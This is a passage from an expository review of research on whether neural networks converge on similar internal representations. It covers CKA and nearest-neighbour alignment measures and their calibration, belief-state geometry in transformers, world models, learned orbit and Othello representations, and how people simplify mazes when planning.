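Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. One first subtracts the average representation from every item's. The similarity K(i,j) of two items is then the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and

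CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √(Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items. CKA is 1 if one network's similarities are a constant multiple of the other's. When each representation is a single number, it equals the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.25 here. The networks agree about which things belong together, but A puts the vehicles between the birds and the trees, while B puts the trees in the middle.

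Huh and colleagues' results depended on how they measured alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that they found only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

### Scores that unrelated networks would get

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these scores are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score. Randomly shuffling network B's column in the example would give an average of 0.2 on both measures. The CKA of 0.25 is therefore hardly above chance, while the neighbour score of 1 is far above it.

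The neighbour score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of how many numbers each representation contains. Huh and colleagues compared 1,024 images with their captions using k = 10, so unrelated networks would score about 1%.

The chance level of CKA depends on the width d, which is how many numbers the representation contains. Suppose two unrelated networks each have d independent features with variance 1. In a sample of n inputs, any two features have some accidental covariance, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² pairs of features across the two networks, so these squares add up to about d²/(n − 1). CKA divides this total by roughly d, which leaves

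chance level of CKA ≈ d/n

when d is much smaller than n. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.05 for 50 features and 0.1 for 100. It rises towards 1 when d is much larger than n. The ratio d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8 in Gröger and colleagues' comparison of real models, although features in real networks are correlated, so their chance level is lower than for independent features.

Depth causes a second problem, because nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of exceeding some high score by accident, the best pair would exceed it 76% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the real effect smaller, but it still grows with depth. Larger models tend to be both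 wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations don't become more alike.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Each shuffle uses the same new order for every layer. After many shuffles they find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the original score s:

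calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
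|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of points can be rotated onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the evidence for global convergence therefore disappeared, but the trend for neighbours hardly changed. A version of CKA that depends mainly on distances between close points showed no agreement after calibration. So the models became more alike in which inputs they place near one another, but not in how near they place them. A comparison of video and language models gave a similar result.

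Gröger and colleagues named this weaker kind of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations. The Platonic hypothesis implies it, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. They note that their results leave the Platonic hypothesis with little support but do not refute it.

Bangachev and colleagues' proposed explanation for this pattern assumes that networks assign a thing the same attributes but weight them differently. For example, suppose a robin is a small red bird, a sparrow is a small brown bird and a fire engine is a large red vehicle. If the similarity of two things is the sum of the squared weights of their shared attributes, a network that weights everything equally gives the robin a similarity of 2 to the sparrow and 1 to the fire engine. In a network that gives colour a weight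 of 1.2 and everything else a weight of 1, the similarities are 2 and 1.44. The sparrow is still nearer, but the distances have changed. If colour had a weight above about 1.41, the fire engine would be nearer, so the explanation works only if the networks' weights don't differ too much.

They also doubt that accidental covariance fully explains why wider models have higher CKA. With more dimensions, attributes can interfere less with one another, which would make wide networks genuinely more alike.

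### Does calibration remove too much?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the CKA trend may have disappeared because Gröger and colleagues took the best pair of layers before calibrating. The threshold then depends on the layers with the highest chance level, even if other layers matched best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.5 and its threshold is 0.2, so its calibrated score is 0.375. A larger model scores 0.6, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.45, so its calibrated score is only 0.27 despite the better match.

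Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's rank by size and its best CKA score with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the scores rose faster with model size than the threshold did. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families. This supports their objection, but not conclusively, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and calibrating each pair of layers before picking the best pair still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, a result they had not expected.

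The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the representations. The usual method clips extreme values and then scales the representations to equal length. With this method, CKA and neighbour scores at the middle layer of BLOOMZ both rose with model size, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, both scores fell with size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. The Aristotelian trend is therefore somewhat uncertain too.

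### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs.

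For the six items, network A's tree links the two birds, the two vehicles and the two trees, then joins the robin to the car and the van to the oak. Network B's tree has the same first three links, but joins the robin to the oak and the elm to the car. The networks share three of the five links, so their score is 0.6.

On the same 204 pairs of models, this score generally rose with model size even after calibration, much as the neighbour score did. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the networks disagreed about its length. When the penalty was set so that a 10% disagreement in distance lost about 60% of the credit, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. A stricter test must lower the scores, as You and colleagues say, but the rise with model size also became flatter, which is more informative. They conclude that relations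 converge at both scales, while distances converge much less.

The evidence about distances seems sound, but the tree is a weak test of global structure. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared, and in the six-item example they make up all of them. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but didn't clearly become more common with model size.

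### Larger test sets

Networks that agree on neighbours may agree only about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to millions of images and captions, and the neighbour score fell substantially. In one of their illustrations, a vision model given a large collection matches a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with the caption of another car of the same make and model, whatever the pose. Both matches are closer than a small collection would allow, but they are no longer the same.

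Koepke and colleagues also report that agreement falls when an image can match many captions and a caption can match many images. They report that newer language models don't continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

Part of the fall occurs because a larger test set compares the networks at a finer scale. The ten nearest images are the nearest 1% of 1,000 images but the nearest 0.001% of a million. When Shi and colleagues increased a test set from 256 images to 16,384, the typical neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. When they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion to the test set, the score stayed nearly constant for the larger values of k they tried.

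Their other comparisons suggest that how finely networks agree depends on what they have in common. Scores between two vision models fell more slowly as the test set grew, and scores between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly fell.

The theory of natural latents gives a reason to expect separately trained networks to agree on some features and not others. A photograph of a vehicle and a typical caption for it each reveal the type of vehicle, so that information is redundant across the two. The caption usually omits the pose, and the exact model may be hard to see in the photograph. Even ideal learners, one trained on photographs and the other on captions, would have no reason to agree on details that only one of them can observe.

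### Networks that have learned nothing

Language models could also resemble each other because people build them in similar ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They then repeated the comparison with untrained models with random parameters.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
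|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest neighbours in common (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

These scores are uncalibrated, so some of the CKA may be due to chance, but chance would produce a neighbour score of only about 0.006. Even an untrained network can give similar representations to texts that contain similar words, and two networks of similar design may do this in similar ways.

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared design and data. The first conclusion follows from the scores, but the second doesn't quite. Training might replace similarity based on wording with similarity based on meaning, so total similarity could fall even as the models came to share more abstractions. Testing this would require comparing texts that have the same meaning but different words.

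This objection is weaker for the comparison between images and captions. An untrained vision model receives pixels and an untrained language model receives words, so similar design alone is unlikely to make them represent the same scenes as alike.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right (CKA of 0.897 against 0.830). The neighbour score showed the same pattern, although the result reversed for mathematics. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which suggests that models should agree most where they represent the world well. The models were also much more alike in earlier layers than in later ones. CKA was 0.875 before the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 after it.

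### Translating between text embeddings

An embedding is a representation that other programs can use, for example to search for documents on similar subjects. With two models' embeddings of the same texts, researchers can fit a map from one model's embeddings to the other's. Jha and co-authors (2025) translated text embeddings between models without using such paired examples.

Such translation is possible in principle if the pattern of similarities is distinctive enough. Suppose two maps show the same villages at different scales, without names and with one map rotated. If the villages are irregularly spaced, the maps can be matched in only one way, but if they form a regular grid, there are several. Successful translation therefore suggests that two models arrange texts in similar and distinctive patterns. *Representing Beauty* (2025) calls this a "strong" form of the Platonic hypothesis,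 because it requires more than agreement about close neighbours.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gröger and colleagues' result, which came from comparing vision models with language models. Two text models receive the same kind of input and were probably trained on much of the same writing. A translation map may also stretch some distances more than others, so its success doesn't show that distances in the two models match.

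### From similar geometry to shared abstractions

Neighbour scores don't directly measure abstractions, which are many-to-one summaries. Two networks might both place photographs of cows close together because both detect cows, or because both detect grass. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, relate this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents dogs or things that look like dogs. Landau and Keren argue that researchers also need to know how the rest of the system uses the state.

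It can help to intervene, either by putting the cow on a beach and checking which images each network now treats as similar, or by changing part of a network's activity and checking how its output changes. Usama and Chang tried the second approach. They trained a simple classifier on one model's activity to predict whether the model's answer would be right. On other models, the classifier's predictions were correct 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common result. When they removed the directions in the activity that this kind of classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed. The models may have shared this information without using it much, but the classifier was barely better than guessing, so this is a weak example of a shared abstraction.

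The agreement between vision and language models is better evidence for natural abstractions, since models trained on quite different kinds of input form some of the same groupings. Those groupings may still come partly from people, who choose what to photograph and which features of a scene to mention. Some of the vision models also learned from labels or captions that people wrote. The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which attributes shared abstractions to similar data and pressures, predicts this agreement too.

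Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones. Their results are consistent with errors that halve when a word is four times as common. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from too little data, and would shrink with more. But these models all learn from human writing, and learners that explored an environment for themselves might not use the same categories.

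## Learners of the same environment compared

Researchers know the exact rules of a simulated environment because they wrote them, which isn't true of photographs and captions. They can train several learners in the same environment and compare what each one learns with what the others learn and with the actual rules.

### Five control tasks

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen in an environment after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared world models with different encoders, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers. Each model also had a predictor, which used the encodings of recent images and actions to predict the encoding of the next image. The predictors all had the same design, a six-layer transformer, which is the type of network behind most language models.

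The encoders came from earlier projects. DINOv2, in four sizes, had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and MAE by filling in missing parts of images. These three are transformers, while the fourth, ResNet, has an older design that scans an image with small filters. Li and colleagues kept all the encoders fixed, so only the predictors learned about the environment. The five simulated tasks were to steer through a maze, get past a wall, push a T-shaped block, move a rope and move a pile of loose particles.

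The reference was the predictor with the smallest DINOv2 encoder, which planned best overall. The nearest-neighbour score measured how similar the other predictors' internal states were to those of the reference. The other DINOv2 models were similar to it from early in training. SigLIP and MAE started less similar but moved closer in most tasks, while ResNet stayed the least similar and showed little sign of converging.

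Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors had simply inherited this similarity from their encoders by comparing the models at three stages. After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the encoders. By the tenth pass they had often become more alike again, but they had not generally become more like their own encoders. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have produced some of the similarity. When training continued to 50 passes, similarity rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and task.

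The ResNet result is hard to interpret because this model also planned badly. It pushed the block successfully in 26% of attempts and passed the wall in 30%, while every other model succeeded in at least 68% and 56%, respectively. Its representations may have differed because of its design or because it had learned less. In the maze, it succeeded in 76% of attempts, slightly more than three of the DINOv2 models, and a plot of its internal states there looked more like the other models'. This is some evidence that the difference arose because it had learned less, but it comes from only one task.

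Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained small networks to translate at the join and at the output, and left everything else unchanged.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in maze | Success at wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP | SigLIP | 100% | 86% |
| MAE | MAE | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
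| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The mixed models did fairly well in the maze, but in the wall task the two that began with MAE almost never succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning there. But MAE by itself succeeded more than half the time, so its first three layers must carry information that its last three can use. The translation must have failed to pass that information on in a form the other models could use.

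The paper's summary score for these experiments is also lenient because it divides a mixed model's success rate by the product of the two original models' rates. At the wall, DINOv2 followed by MAE scores 0.42 / (0.90 × 0.56) = 0.83, although it succeeds less often than either original model.

Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to fixed encoders, one family of world models and five simulated tasks. They also compared the networks only with each other. Two networks could agree even if both left out something important about the environment, so a stronger test would compare them with the environment's true state.

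### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model makes this comparison possible. It is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and can at best have a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. Let η be the present belief, and let Tᵢⱼ(x) be the probability that the process, if in state i, emits symbol x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new probability of state j is

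η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / Σₖ Σᵢ ηᵢTᵢₖ(x)

For example, suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point.

| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Forecast that next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 33% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |

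The first and last rows give the same forecast for the next digit but contain different beliefs. If the next digit is 0, the observer in the last row knows that a 1 must follow, while the observer in the first row can give a 1 a probability of only 2/3. To keep predicting well, an observer must therefore remember more than the current forecast.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol keeps track of beliefs about the hidden state of the process generating the symbols. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

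The transformer's last layer represented each sequence by 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the three correct probabilities. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the correct beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

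Mess3 can't show that the network represents beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that, in Mess3, a linear map converts the probabilities of the next symbol into beliefs. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

Shai and colleagues' other process avoids this problem. It emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The regression recovered them only when it could use all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the correct distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-digit forecasts with an R² of 0.31 (R² is the share of variation that a fit explains).

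The network therefore kept distinctions it didn't need for its next forecast, as it would if it were tracking the causal states of the process. But good prediction doesn't require a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the same process perfectly without one.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, and all of them learned nearly the same geometry for each process. Untrained networks fit it poorly.

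For two of the three processes, no hidden Markov model with finitely many states produces the right probabilities, but a linear model that updates a short list of numbers does. The networks' activity matched these lists better than it matched a conventional approximation based on the last three symbols. The linear models are essentially Cifuentes's linear transducers without actions, so the result gives some support to his suspicion that networks favour such transducers.

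### Language models that had never met the process

Balcells and colleagues looked for the same geometry in six publicly available language models. Without training the models further, they gave them 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov processes. Thirty of the processes were newly designed, so the models are unlikely to have encountered them. The models' forecasts typically improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

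Balcells and colleagues also changed the models' activity over the last ten letters to represent a different belief, and the forecasts shifted towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not shift them that way. This is better evidence than regression alone that the models use what the researchers read out. But a belief contains the forecast for the next letter, so the intervention may have worked through that part alone. The researchers say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later forecasts. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

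If a sequence comes from two agents responding to each other, an observer needs beliefs about both. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that these beliefs stay separable if they start out uncorrelated. For agents with three and four hidden states, an observer can then store 3 + 4 = 7 probabilities instead of 12, one for each combination of states. Transformers trained on the agents' joint output, a single stream of symbols, developed separate linear representations of the two sets of beliefs.

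### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In these experiments, networks that predicted well also learned the description that theory recommends. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report a transformer that predicted well without learning that description. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999.

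The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the transformer had learned this law, it should have needed only a little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

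They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a search program to find a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. When they instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the search program found Newton's law.

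Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the transformer's input data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each treated as a separate symbol, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't compute the force between two objects without representing the distance between them.

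Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that the transformers would learn to cope with small errors. They varied how many past positions each transformer could use, and tried to read out two descriptions of the orbit: the force on the planet, and the size and shape of the ellipse along which it moves. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why.

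| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Over a short time step, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next, so a transformer given two positions can predict well by calculating the force. A transformer given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to all of them and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise, and the transformers given more positions had lower forecasting errors.

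Learners of the same environment can therefore all predict it well and still form different abstractions. These transformers had the same design and training data, and differed only in how much of the past they could use. The evidence is limited because an R² of 0.9 means that each transformer also contained a good deal of information about the other description, and Liu and colleagues did not change each network's activity to find out which description it used.

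Liu and colleagues suspect that a force law would extend better to new conditions, but they didn't test this. A test could push the planet partway round its orbit. A model using the force law would need only two positions after the push to calculate where the planet goes next. A transformer that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would still be including positions from the old orbit, so it would probably make errors for longer.

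### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the board game Othello, giving them only lists of moves. The networks' top predictions for the next move were legal about 90% of the time. To test whether the networks had learned to track the board, the researchers assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to every board position and trained each network further on a few labeled examples. A network that represents games by their board positions should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to games that lead to different boards.

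The transformer scored 0.62 out of 1 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for a transformer never trained on Othello. The other four networks also scored lower after training on Othello. The networks were especially likely to treat two boards alike when both boards allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often drew one with discs in the wrong places but the right legal moves.

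This may not contradict Shai and colleagues' finding that networks distinguish histories with the same next forecast, because the two experiments test different things. Regression shows what information is present somewhere in a network, while Vafa and colleagues' method shows which information the network relies on when it learns something new. In the process with two random digits, the distinctions between histories were spread across the layers and were no longer clear in the last one. Othello also requires such distinctions, since two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different moves later. If a network trained on Othello represents them in the same way, it could contain more information about the board than it readily uses in a new task.

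### People planning through a maze

People also leave out details they could easily have kept. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) asked people to move a dot through a maze around several obstacles, then rate how aware they had been of each one. In other versions, the researchers tested participants' memory for the obstacles, or hid the obstacles and recorded which ones people uncovered with the mouse.

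Ho and colleagues' model assumes that people plan as if only some of the obstacles existed. The value of a simplified maze c is

V(c) = U(plan made using c) − C(c)

where U is how well the plan works in the real maze, and C is the number of obstacles in c. The model gives simplified mazes with higher values a higher probability, and then adds up these probabilities to predict how likely people are to represent each obstacle.

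Suppose a wall blocks the direct route to the goal, and a fence blocks the shorter of the two ways around the wall. A bush stands beside the start but isn't in the way.

| Obstacles represented | Moves needed | Moves plus obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| Wall | 20 | 21 |
| Wall and fence | 14 | 16 |
| Wall, fence and bush | 14 | 17 |

The best simplification includes the wall and fence but leaves out the bush, even though the bush is closer to the start. If the goal were behind the bush, the best simplification of the same maze would include the bush and might leave out the fence.

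People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would represent, remembered those obstacles better and uncovered them more. The model's predictions still helped explain these results after the researchers accounted for several other theories of planning and for simpler explanations, such as how close an obstacle was to the start or to the best route.

The model doesn't explain how people find a good simplification. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible simplifications, and making a plan for each would take far more work than solving the full maze once. People may use quick rules that usually lead to similar choices. The experiments concern only what people represent while planning one route. Someone who had to find many routes through the same maze would have reason to remember more of it, as Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests for agents that face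 many changes.

### Sorting objects

Researchers can compare the features that people and networks use to sort everyday objects, even though there is no known correct description of those objects. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. From millions of these choices, researchers can calculate a small set of dimensions, such as "is an animal" or "is red", that together predict which object people will pick.

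Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the dimensions underlying people's choices with those of a network trained to classify photographs. They simulated the network's choices from the similarity of its internal states. Most of the human dimensions concerned what kind of thing an object is or what it is for. The network had some dimensions like these but relied much more on visual properties such as colour, shape and texture. A human dimension and a network dimension that seemed to mean the same thing could still give high scores to different images.

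Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a closer match in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also accepts images. The 66 dimensions derived from these choices were easy to interpret and grouped objects much as people do, though not identically.

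Training probably explains much of the difference. A classifier can use any visual cue that separates its labels, whereas a language model has to predict what people write about objects, which is often about what the objects are and what people do with them. The language model's closer match with people is therefore weak evidence that the categories come from the objects themselves.
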